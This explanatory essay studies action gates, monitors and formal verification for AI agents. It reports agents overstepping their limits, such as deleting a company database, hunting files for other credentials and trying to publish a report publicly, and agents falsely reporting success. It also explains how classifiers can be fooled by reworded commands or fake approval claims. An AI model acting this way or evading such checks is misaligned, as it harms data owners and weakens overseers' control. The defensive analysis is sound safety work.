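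Restoring a checkpoint can also make the backup gate's records wrong. Suppose a remote table is marked SAVED at checkpoint *k*. The agent changes the table, which moves it to UNSAVED, and then restores *k*. If the checkpoint includes the gate's records but not the table, the restore marks the table SAVED again, although its new contents have no backup. The gate should keep its records outside the checkpoint and update them according to what the restore changed.

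Restoring a file or database is also a write, since it replaces the current contents. Railway partly addresses this by restoring the backup to a new volume and keeping the previous one. However, the restore also removes all backups newer than the one restored. If an agent restores Monday's backup on Thursday, it loses the copies from Tuesday and Wednesday, so a gate has to treat the restore as a deletion.

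Reversing an agent's actions one by one is less reliable than restoring a copy. Vanlightly describes a user's report about Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The agent tried to create a folder, did not notice that the command had failed, and destroyed files by moving them to the nonexistent folder. When the user asked it to undo the moves, it could not, because the files were gone. Vanlightly argues that recovery may have to happen outside the agent, because the same wrong assumptions about the files that caused the loss can also make the repair fail.

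### What a copy cannot restore

"Backed up", "reversible" and "harmless" are easy to confuse, but an action can be the first without being either of the others.

| What the agent does | Does a copy of the data exist? | Can the owner reverse the effect? | What harm may remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a port number, and the owner restores the file a minute later | yes | yes | almost none |
| Deletes the PocketOS database | yes, at another site | yes, for the data | an outage of more than 30 hours |
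| Emails a price list to a competitor | yes | no, once somebody has read it | the competitor knows the prices |
| Pays the wrong supplier | yes, in the accounts | only if the supplier or a bank returns the money | delay, fees or the whole sum |
| Publishes a customer's medical record | yes | no | the loss of privacy |

The last three actions do not damage any data, so a backup cannot undo them. Restoring an older copy of the accounts, for example, would remove the record of a payment without returning the money. A further action, such as requesting a refund or changing a leaked password, can sometimes limit the damage, but it may depend on other people and may come too late. The gate needs other rules for these actions, such as a spending limit, a person's approval or a delay before an email is sent.

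Even a complete restore of one system can cause trouble in others. When Crane restored the three-month-old database, his newest customers were missing from it, but Stripe, the payment company, still had their records and kept billing them. He expected the mismatch to take weeks to clean up. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS worked from the old copy until Railway recovered the newer data two days later. Any booking a rental firm entered in those two days would have been in the old copy but missing from the recovered database, so somebody would have had to merge the two.

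An owner who controls all the connected systems can back them up at the same moment and restore them together. PocketOS could not do this with Stripe, because customers cannot restore a payment company's records to an earlier date.

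## Checks that can be wrong, and agents that respond to them

A program can check whether two volume IDs match, but nobody can write an exact test for whether data is worth keeping. Suppose an owner limits the backup rule to important data to avoid backing up every scratch file. The gate then needs a predicate `important(f)`, and the obvious way to evaluate it is to ask a language model, which will sometimes be wrong. Ray's theorem about enforceable rules assumes that every predicate is correct, so it doesn't cover this gate.

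### Lookups and judgements

| Question | How a gate can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the backup have the same path as this write? | Compare the two paths |
| Does the copy match the file? | Compute and compare both checksums |
| Would this payment exceed today's limit for the recipient? | Add it to a running total |
| Does this shell command destroy anything? | Judge the text of the command |
| Is this data important? | Judge the contents and their use |
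| Did the user authorise this deletion? | Judge the conversation |

The division depends partly on what the gate can observe. *Tether*, for example, checks the changes from a trial run, so it needs little judgement about what a command destroys. No similar method can check whether a file is important, because its contents don't show whether anybody will need it next month.

A rule can also combine both kinds of question. For the command `./cleanup.sh`, a model could judge which files the script would delete, and ordinary code could then look up whether each file has a fresh backup. The model's errors still matter, but they are limited to identifying the files.

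### Misses and false blocks

Ray calls the fallible component a *judge*. The judge gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. The *miss rate* is the share of rule-breaking actions that the gate lets through, and the *false-block rate* is the share of rule-keeping actions that it blocks. If one command in a thousand breaks the rule and both rates are 5%, a thousand commands produce about 50 false blocks and one correct block.

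Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false blocks. Suppose a judge gives only three scores:

| Score | Share of destructive commands | Share of harmless commands | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% | 14 |
| Medium | 25% | 15% | 1.7 |
| Low | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

If the gate blocks only commands with high scores, it misses 30% of destructive commands and blocks 5% of harmless ones. If it also blocks those with medium scores, it misses 5% and blocks 20%. An owner who tolerates a miss rate of 10% can have the gate block all high-scoring commands and a random 80% of medium-scoring ones. The miss rate is then 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 10%, and the false-block rate is 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 17%.

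By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, no other rule based on this score can do better than 17% at that miss rate. The best rule blocks in order of the ratio in the last column, highest first, because this gives the most detection for each false block. Ray applies the lemma to gates and concludes that no wrapper or combination of judges can beat this limit if it uses only the same information.

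More information can lower the limit, although a particular model may use it badly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews a coding agent's riskier actions using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When the developers added the agent's messages and the tools' outputs, the classifier performed worse on overeager actions. But they later gave it the repository's git status before commands such as `git reset --hard`, which destroys work only if there are uncommitted changes. Without the status, the classifier can't reliably tell whether such a command would destroy work.

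Auto mode also shows the trade-off in a real product. A fast filter checks each action, and a slower stage rechecks any the filter flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The false-block rates come from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. The miss rates come from only 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted, so one action changes them by almost two percentage points. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting shared history.

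Auto mode also allows edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, so the classifier can't enforce the backup rule on them. Anthropic's reason is that users can review these edits through version control. But version control can restore only committed versions, so an edit can still destroy uncommitted work.

Human reviewers also miss dangerous actions, possibly far more often than automated checks do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The gap between the testers and auto mode is large, even considering that the testers worked in a test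 environment with none of their own data at risk and that Anthropic sells the product being tested.

### Errors over a whole run

A small miss rate adds up. Suppose an agent makes 20 rule-breaking attempts in a run and the gate misses each with probability 5%. The chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 64%

Most agents break rules less often. If each of 20 steps breaks the rule with probability 10%, the chance of a violation getting through at any one step is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, and over the run it is:

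1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, that the rates stay the same throughout, and that a block doesn't affect what the agent proposes next. The steps probably aren't independent when a model checks similar commands. If the judge misclassifies `./cleanup.sh` once, it will probably misclassify it all 20 times. In the extreme case, where it misses either all the attempts or none, the chance of a violation is only 5%. Without an assumption about how the errors are related, the only upper limit is the sum of the separate risks, here 20 × 5% = 100%.

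False blocks accumulate in the same way. If a check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of being blocked at least once. If every false block ended the run, few long tasks would finish.

### Setting the threshold from examples

An owner who wants a miss rate of at most *a* has to choose a threshold without knowing how the judge will score future violations. *Conformal calibration* uses a sample of known violations instead:

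1. Collect *n* actions that break the rule, and have the judge score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute *k* = ⌊(*n* + 1)*a*⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold. If *k* is 0, block everything.

Suppose the owner has 39 examples and wants a miss rate of 5%. Then *k* = 40 × 0.05 = 2, so the gate blocks any action that scores at least as high as the second-lowest example. A future violation gets through only if it scores lower than that example, which puts it in one of the lowest two places when all 40 scores are ranked together. If it comes from the same pool as the examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 40 places, so the probability that it gets through is 2/40 = 5%.

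The result is a certificate that the miss rate is at most *a*, whatever the distribution of scores. This miss rate is averaged over possible samples as well as future violations, so an owner with an unlucky sample may get a threshold with a higher miss rate. The certificate doesn't limit false blocks, so even a judge that scores at random can meet any target by blocking almost everything.

The method needs enough examples for *k* to be at least 1, which means (*n* + 1)*a* ≥ 1, or:

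*n* ≥ 1/*a* − 1

A 10% target therefore needs 9 violations, a 5% target needs 19 and a 1% target needs 99. With 18 example violations, a new violation has a 1 in 19 (5.3%) chance of scoring below all of them, so even the lowest example's score is too high a threshold for a 5% target.

Ray's experiment ran into this limit. His main test set had 35 violations. He repeatedly split it in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. Each half had only 17 or 18 violations, so at the 5% target all 23 judges blocked everything. Using all 35 for calibration would have given *k* = 1 but left no violations for the test.

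At the 10% target, *k* was 1. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model, as the judge, the gate missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless items. At the 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the statistical upper limit was 26.4%, so Ray doesn't treat the result as confirming that the gate met the target.

Limiting misses over a whole run requires more examples. To keep the chance of any miss below 5% over 20 steps, without assuming that misses are independent, the owner can divide the 5% by 20. The resulting limit of 0.25% per step requires 399 examples. Such examples are scarce because somebody has to catch a real agent attempting something dangerous. Ray also shows how to calibrate on entire runs, which avoids dividing the limit, but the recorded runs must then resemble future ones. Runs recorded without a gate may not resemble them, because a gate changes what the agent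 does.

### What the judges could and could not detect

Ray's test set, taken from AgentDojo, contained 97 ordinary user requests and 35 goals that an attacker tries to make the agent pursue. These were instructions in words, without the tool calls that would carry them out, so the results are weak evidence of how well the same judges would recognise a destructive shell command.

Ray compared the judges without choosing a threshold, using the probability that a judge scores a random violation higher than a random harmless item. A judge that guesses gets 0.5. The 23 judges ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models were not consistently better. None was demonstrably better than Gemma-2-9B, which scored 0.81, but the sample was too small to rule out moderate differences.

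The source of an instruction can matter more than its wording. In another test, Ray made 123 pairs of items. The two items in each pair had the same action and instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that ignores the source gets 50%. A three-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 56.1% of pairs, counting ties as half, and a seven-billion-parameter model did so in 96.7%.

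Attackers can also try to mislead the judge. Ray added a short claim of prior administrator approval to each of the 35 violations and tested 11 judges, keeping the threshold at 0.5. The miss rate clearly rose for eight judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 22.9% to 80%. The results for the other three were inconclusive, and two of these, both Claude models, missed fewer violations with the added claim.

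A conformal certificate no longer holds in this case, because the altered violations don't come from the same pool as the examples. Ray's bound for a whole run adds the number of steps times the largest possible rise in the miss rate. With rises as large as these, the bound quickly reaches 100%. A stricter threshold can restore the certificate only if somebody has shown that the rise is smaller than the permitted miss rate per step.

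The owner can instead keep persuasive text away from the judge. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations and the tools' outputs before its classifier reads the transcript, so the agent can't use them to argue for its command. A misleading comment inside the command would presumably still reach the classifier. A checksum comparison doesn't have this weakness because its result depends only on the files' contents.

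### Telling the judge where the rule ends

Some errors occur because the rule is ambiguous. "Never permanently delete data" doesn't specify whether it covers emptying a temporary file or writing a script that contains `rm` without running it. Beno (2026) tested how much it helps to state in the rule how to treat such cases, in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*. He works at Agent Approve, which is building a product around these checks.

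The study used *decision models*, which take a description of an action and a list of questions and return a probability for each question without writing any text. Beno evaluated 22 of them and two general language models on 2,643 synthetic tool calls. GPT-6 wrote and labelled the calls, and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them again without seeing the original labels. The main results cover 23 rules and 1,108 calls that Beno set aside before running any model.

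One condition stated each rule in a single sentence, and the other added examples and counterexamples. For the rule on permanent deletion, the examples included `rm`, emptying a file and SQL's `DELETE`. The counterexamples included moving a file to the trash, dry runs, and text that merely mentions a deletion command.

| Model | Violations missed, short rule → with examples | Harmless actions interrupted, short rule → with examples |
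|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 10.7% → 1.8% | 30.6% → 4.8% |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 10.7% → 1.4% | 11.5% → 6.3% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 13.0% → 1.5% | 21.8% → 11.5% |
| Clef Flash | 46.0% → 19.9% | 12.3% → 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 30.5% → 7.5% | 11.9% → 16.3% |

With the longer rules, misses fell for all 23 models available for this comparison, and interruptions fell for 22. Both can fall without contradicting the Neyman–Pearson lemma because the longer text gives the judge information it lacked. But the labels follow the same detailed boundaries as the longer rules. As Beno acknowledges, an apparent miss under the short rule may be a reasonable narrower reading of it. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the judge interpreting the rule as the labels do.

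The models did more than match command names. When Beno replaced the names in the examples with descriptions of what the commands do, the detection rates of the ten strongest models changed by half a point or less, while six weaker models lost 2 to 10 points. Detection also improved for 22 of 23 models on 320 calls from new scenarios.

Interruptions are much more common than false alarms on a single rule. With short rules, Jev raised a false alarm on 2.5% of the checks where a rule did not apply. But each harmless action went through 23 checks, and one false alarm was enough to interrupt it, so Jev interrupted nearly a third of the harmless actions. An owner who adds rules should therefore count interruptions per action.

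A check can also fail when a long command is truncated. When Beno cut actions longer than 16 kibibytes down to their first 16, the detection rate of ten models fell from 100% to 65.2%. Only 20 actions were that long, but the reason for the drop is clear. A judge that receives only the beginning of a script can't detect that its last line deletes a folder.

One version of Beno's deletion rule includes the words "an earlier backup does not change the deletion". This suits the backup rule well, because the model then has to judge only whether the command deletes something, and the gate can look up the backup. The gate would also need Beno's separate rule for replacing file contents, because his deletion rule doesn't cover overwriting.

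### What agents do after a block

Suppose the gate blocks a write to `deploy.yaml` because the file has no backup. The agent might stop and report the problem, make the backup and try again, repeat the same call, or look for another way to change the file. Its response depends on the model and the message it receives.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) includes a small test in which a coding agent was forbidden to access some data. With the software layer under study switched on, the agent stopped in all 12 runs. It made one request, reported the access problem and wrote no result file.

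Compliance was much rarer in the LeanGuard tests. Sankar and colleagues found that when refusals gave no explanation, agents met the missing requirement and successfully repeated the call for only 5.5% of denied actions. When refusals named the violated rule and included a hint, the share rose to 9.1%. Some requirements were impossible to meet, so neither share could have reached 100%. The explanations also reduced blocked calls across the five models from 983 to 719. For the smallest model, attempts per denied action fell from about 1.9 to 1.4.

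If the gate checks an exact predicate, repeating a call wastes time but does no harm, because the answer stays the same until a backup exists. If the gate relies on a fallible judge, each rewording is another chance for the judge to miss a forbidden call. For example, if an agent words the same forbidden deletion in three ways and the judge misses each with an independent probability of 17%, at least one version gets through in 43% of cases. A helpful explanation of a refusal may make this easier for an agent that an attacker has hijacked.

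An agent's workaround can also be worse than the original action. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another of its internal examples, an agent hit a login error and began searching files for other credentials, much as the agent at PocketOS did. Ordinary errors led to the workarounds in these cases, but a refusal from a gate could do the same.

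Designers therefore tell the agent how to respond to a block and limit its attempts. The prompt in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) lets the agent either refuse the task or propose a revised call, which the guardrail checks again. Auto mode tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. The agent may still ignore these instructions, since they are only part of a prompt.

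A retry limit applies whether or not the agent cooperates. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guardrail returns feedback until the agent has used up its retries, then blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. Auto mode hands control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is present. Anthropic says that within those limits a false block usually means one retry, which makes the occasional mistake tolerable on a long task.

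### Testing the agent with the gate in place

Because a block changes what the agent does next, a judge's error rates on recorded actions don't determine what will happen in use. Ray proves this with two systems that each propose two actions. The first action has, say, a 50% chance of breaking the rule, and the judge gives every action the same score.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Second action if the gate allowed the first | always keeps the rule | always keeps the rule |
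| Second action if the gate blocked the first | always keeps the rule | breaks the rule half the time |

Without a gate, the systems produce the same traces, and the judge has the same error rates on both. If the owner tolerates no violations, the gate has to block every first action because the score is useless, and half of those blocks are false. In system A, the gate can then allow the second action. In system B, allowing it would cause half of all runs to end in a violation, so the gate must block the second action too, which raises the average number of false blocks per run from 0.5 to 1.

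Recordings made without a gate do not distinguish A from B, so the owner cannot use them to work out which gate is needed. Someone has to run the agent again with the gate in place and record what it does after each block. *OSGuard* (2026) tests its guardrail both on single prepared actions and in live tasks where the agent revises a blocked action.

Ray also ran such a test on AgentDojo, with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent and attackers' instructions hidden in the data it read. He ran the same 949 combinations of task and attack without a gate and with each of two gates:

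| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7B model, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3B model, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most attacks, but only by blocking nearly four in five calls. In the office-work tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The milder gate did little harm, but its effect on attacks was not statistically clear. Both the agent and the judges are small, older models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

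Ray then repeated 389 of the combinations and compared the results pair by pair. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, and five succeeded only with it. For the milder gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs, but Ray attributes the five to blocks that led the agent to act differently, after which another attack worked. A test on recorded calls would have missed all five.

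An owner who knows how the agent tends to respond to a block can design the gate accordingly. Ray worked out a small example in which a blocked agent makes a second proposal, and the judge always gives that proposal the same low score. The second proposal breaks the rule 60% of the time if the blocked one scored high, but only 2% if it scored low. With a 5% limit on unsafe runs, the best gate that remembers the earlier score blocks 0.55 harmless proposals per run on average. The best gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and the best gate with a fixed threshold blocks 1.14. Auto mode's count of recent denials is a crude memory of this kind.

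## Whether enforced rules make an agent safe

Some researchers claim that enforcement can secure safety whatever the agent wants. If the software around the agent refuses every harmful action, it makes no difference whether the model is honest, confused or under an attacker's control. The argument has four premises:

1. The harms to be prevented can be written as rules on actions.
2. The gate can decide whether an action breaks those rules.
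3. Every effect that the rules concern passes through the gate.
4. The agent cannot alter the gate.

If all four are true and the gate refuses every action that breaks a rule, those harms do not occur. Engineers can work towards the last three, for example by choosing rules that need no judgement and by keeping passwords away from the agent. But improving the gate does not help prevent a harm that nobody has expressed as a rule.

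### A proof that covers every possible model

Moon and Varshney (2026) make the strongest form of the argument in *Containment Verification*. They want agents to have a safeguard like a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity when active control fails, so their proof assumes nothing about the model. In Dafny, the program verifier that Soteria uses for its plans, they declare a procedure that returns an action and leave its body empty. Dafny must then allow for every action of the declared type, and accepts the proof only if the surrounding software handles all of them correctly.

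The proof compares a short specification with a detailed model of the software. In both, the software is in a state *s*, receives an action *a*, emits an event *e* and moves to a state *s′*. The event is the effect on the outside world, or "no effect" if the software refuses the action. The policy is a test Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) on each step. For the backup rule, *s* would include the set of saved files, and Π would be false only when *e* is a write to an existing file outside that set. Dafny has to establish three things:

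- In the specification, every step passes the policy test, whatever actions arrive.
- The detailed model starts in a state that matches the specification's, and each of its steps has a matching step there with the same action.
- If a step in the specification passes its test, the matching step in the detailed model passes too.

For any sequence of actions, matching the steps one at a time gives a run of the specification with the same actions. Every step of that run passes the test, so every step of the detailed model does too. This argument doesn't depend on the AI model's training or aims, so it also holds for a more capable AI model.

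Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents, with an interface of four kinds of action. Their policy restricts reads to one folder and calls to listed tools, and it limits the number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs for two example agents, and Dafny accepted them all. The small interface matters because if a permitted action is "run any shell command", the proof establishes very little about what that command does.

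To apply the result to a real computer, Moon and Varshney assume *effect exclusivity*, a form of complete mediation in which every external effect available to the agent appears as an event in the formal model. The theorem would not cover a direct network connection or an operating system bug, so they recommend a sandbox underneath.

They also exclude properties that depend on what a text means, such as truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation. An agent may therefore be able to get a person to do what the rules forbid it to do itself. Suppose an agent may not write to a payroll table but may email the payroll clerk. If it persuades the clerk to enter a false salary, the only event at the boundary is an email to a permitted address.

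The policy can also fail to express what the owner meant, and a version of this happened in their own tests. The specification template had no field for what one of the agents did. When the Claude models could read the agent's code, they left the nearest field empty, so a rule about that field held for every run because there was nothing in it to check. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three automated quality checks.

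### Safety as a runtime contract

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, that the software around the model should enforce safety as a contract, both by blocking dangerous actions and by requiring evidence that the agent has done its work. They collected 52 publicly reported incidents from March 2016 to January 2026 and judged whether layered controls could have prevented each one. They classed 40 as fully preventable and 11 as partly preventable. The remaining incident involved Meta's CICERO, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, and they classed it as mainly a problem with the system's own goals.

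The survey gives some support to the premise that harms can be written as rules, since most of these incidents involved something a control could have stopped. But it is easier to think of the right control after an incident. The controls also include output filters, which often rely on a fallible classifier, so "preventable" does not mean that an exact rule would have been enough. Ng and colleagues treat the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as causal proof for each case.

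They are less careful about training, which they call irrelevant or counterproductive in each of their opening examples. Those examples are all accidents, so they can't show how many other accidents training prevented.

### A perfect backup and the wrong salaries

Suppose a company asks an agent to raise all salaries by 3% before the monthly payment run. Ana earns $4,800 a month and Ben earns $5,000. The agent copies the payroll table to separate storage that it cannot modify, and the gate confirms that the copy matches and restores correctly. The agent then mixes up two rows when it writes the new salaries, and that night the bank pays Ana $5,150 and Ben $4,944.

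The run follows the strong reading of the backup rule, and the copy meets every condition for a usable backup. The owner can restore the table within minutes, but doing so does not reverse the payments. Ana still has $206 too much, and Ben is $206 short and may have missed a rent payment.

The owner could add rules about the salaries themselves:

| Rule for a payroll write | Does it stop the mix-up? | A correct change that it blocks |
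|---|---|---|
| The total may rise by at most 5% | No, the total rises by 3% | Salaries for several new employees |
| No salary may change by more than 10% | No, Ana's rises by 7.3% and Ben's falls by 1.1% | A promotion with a 15% raise |
| No salary may fall | Yes, because Ben's falls | A move to part-time work |
| Each new salary must be 1.03 times the old one | Yes | Every other kind of payroll change |

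The rule against falling salaries works here partly by luck. If Ana had earned $4,900, the same mistake would have set Ben's salary to $5,047, and the gate would have allowed it.

The exact formula catches any wrong figure in this task. But anyone who can write it can also use a short conventional program to calculate the salaries without an agent. Most work that people give to agents has no such formula. Even in this task, the manager may have meant the raise for only one department, and then both the agent and the rule would be wrong.

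### Specifying harm

The payroll owner knows what a wrong salary is, but for many other harms, nobody has a definition that a program could apply. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that this is true of most or all of the AI threats that matter most. It criticizes a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines with proofs that they cannot produce anything dangerous. The essay argues that proving an arbitrary sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body. In 2022, the state of the art was a simulation of one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

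Misinformation may be even harder. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, so checking the photograph alone isn't enough to detect misinformation. A chatbot's developer doesn't know where an answer will end up or who will read it.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) represents harm as an event *H* that either happens or does not, without defining what counts as harm, and derives cautious upper limits on its probability. A verifier can then refuse an action if the limit is too high. The method works with many definitions of harm, but somebody has to supply one before it can be used to assess a particular action.

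Defenders of enforcement reply that owners don't need a general definition of harm. One commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that the paper attacks a stronger proposal than its opponents made. They had suggested synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a much narrower requirement than "nothing harmful". The constraints on Weld and Etzioni's softbot similarly named particular conditions to protect.

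This reply seems right. The backup rule, for example, requires no theory of harm and would prevent many real losses. But the reply also narrows the argument's conclusion, since "those harms do not occur" now covers only the harms that somebody has listed. An owner can try to avoid this by listing what the agent may do and refusing everything else. That stops unforeseen kinds of action, but the payroll agent caused its damage with a kind of action its job required.

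### Guarantees about a model of the world

A more ambitious answer is to extend the proof beyond the action to its consequences. The best-known advocate of this approach is David Dalrymple (davidad), lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A *world model* describes how the AI system's environment behaves, a *safety specification* states what must hold, and a *verifier* produces a guarantee, possibly a probabilistic one, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to the specification, and it should err on the side of caution where it is uncertain.

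For payroll, the world model would include the payment run, the employment contracts and the time when the bank takes the data. The specification might be that the probability of paying anyone the wrong amount stays below one in ten thousand. A verifier could then reject the mixed-up table, because in the model it leads to a wrong payment a few hours later. The backup rule contains a much simpler world model, in which the only harm from a bad write is the loss of the old contents. That is accurate for a draft report, but a bad write to a payroll table on the evening before payday can also lead to wrong payments.

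Dalrymple pursued the idea as director of the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected, so the programme would now broaden its mathematical toolkit instead of paying for specialised AI systems to use it. His preferred demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

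His successor, Ammann, describes the programme's current aims in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. According to the thesis, timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely, and the programme's initial focus is cybersecurity. The programme is still working on a common language for models of software, physical systems and uncertain environments. A specification in this language could limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

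Critics doubt that this solves the original problem. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis says of the problem that "you've just moved it around a bit". In his view, someone must now show that the world model is close enough to reality, and he would rather spend that time examining the threats directly. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software. The proofs did not cover the landing itself. By one analysis the essay cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

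Omohundro defended the approach in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be provably safe. He added that engineering disciplines already have formal models of their subjects. But when another commenter asked whether he meant to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he described the narrower aim of protecting software, hardware and other infrastructure against attacks by AI.

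The critics are right that a world model moves the problem, but moving it can still be useful. An accountant can read and correct a written model of the payroll process, and the company can use it again next month. A written model of how a chatbot's answers affect an election would be much less convincing. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and part of the programme aims to help people check these.

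### Permitted steps that add up

Even a well-chosen rule can fail if it is applied to each action separately. Suppose the gate limits every salary change to 10%, and an agent raises Ben's salary by 9% three times in one afternoon. Each change is within the limit, but together they raise his salary from $5,000 to $6,475.

The usual remedy is to make the rule depend on the trace. If the gate stores each salary at the start of the month and measures changes from that figure, it blocks the second raise, which would bring the total increase to 18.8%. Moon and Varshney's proof allows for such rules because their policy can refer to the state of the software, and their limit on the number of steps is a simple example of one. If several agents can change salaries, their gates need a shared record.

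Enforcing a rule works whenever the gate can calculate the forbidden result from what it observes. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes a case where it can't, in which a database server somewhere on the internet has an undiscovered bug that a particular series of ordinary requests will trigger. To prove that a program never sends that series, someone would need the server's code and a description of every way it could go wrong.

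### Work that the agent leaves undone

The gate cannot make the agent do its work, so an agent can follow every rule about writing to the payroll table by never writing to it. If nobody notices, no one gets paid, which is worse than the mix-up between Ana and Ben.

Ng and colleagues partly address this with *evidence-gated submission*, in which the software accepts a task as finished only if the trace contains specified items that a conventional program can check without relying on the model's own account. For payroll, the program could compare the bank's list of payments with the contracts. Each entry in the trace also carries a checksum that depends on the previous one, so later changes to the record would be detectable.

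They examined 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which an AI system reported success although its output was false, broken, incomplete or harmful. They judged that a simple check would have exposed each one, such as looking up a citation (eight cases) or running a test (seven). Of the 12 agent systems and test environments they reviewed, 11 recorded the outputs of tools, but only two had a documented requirement for such checks. Most leave the user to examine the evidence they collect.

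Evidence of completion is of little use unless it comes before the consequences. The comparison with the contracts has to run before the bank takes the data to catch the mixed-up salaries in time, because by the next morning it can only identify who was paid the wrong amount. Ng and colleagues accept that a destructive action needs a gate beforehand, and that an unreliable test produces unreliable verdicts.

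The check also can't pay the salaries itself, but it can refuse to close the task, and an alarm can alert the payroll clerk at noon that the work is unfinished. A company that wants more certainty could have a conventional program pay last month's salaries if no verified table exists by the deadline, much as a gate can make a missing backup itself. This requires someone to have decided in advance what substitute is tolerable, and there may not be one for an agent that is supposed to diagnose a patient or answer an emergency call.

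### What each side accepts

The defenders claim less than the slogan "safe whatever the agent wants" implies. Moon and Varshney write that a verified layer is "not a complete safety solution" and should work alongside training, sandboxes and other methods. Ng and colleagues exclude tasks without a checkable standard from their contract, and would have a person approve any action in those tasks that can't be safely repeated. Dalrymple has left ARIA and now works mainly on making AI systems wise and good. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said Safeguarded AI was meant to contain an unsafe AI and release only products, such as software, that come with proofs. He said it was never meant to prove an AI safe.

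The critics do not oppose enforcement or verification as such. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* recommends verifying the code of important AI systems because these systems may soon run power plants and water treatment works. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* wants formal methods to be used alongside a variety of other approaches. Neither source gives a reason to let an agent overwrite a database that has no backup.

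The survey by Ng and colleagues and the essay on the Alignment Forum still differ on how much of the danger can be put into rules. The survey suggests that most of it can, but according to the essay, most serious threats will probably be hard to describe formally. Both estimates could be correct, because the survey counts accidents that have already happened, such as deleted databases and leaked data, while the essay is mainly about engineered viruses, mass deception and loss of control over AI.
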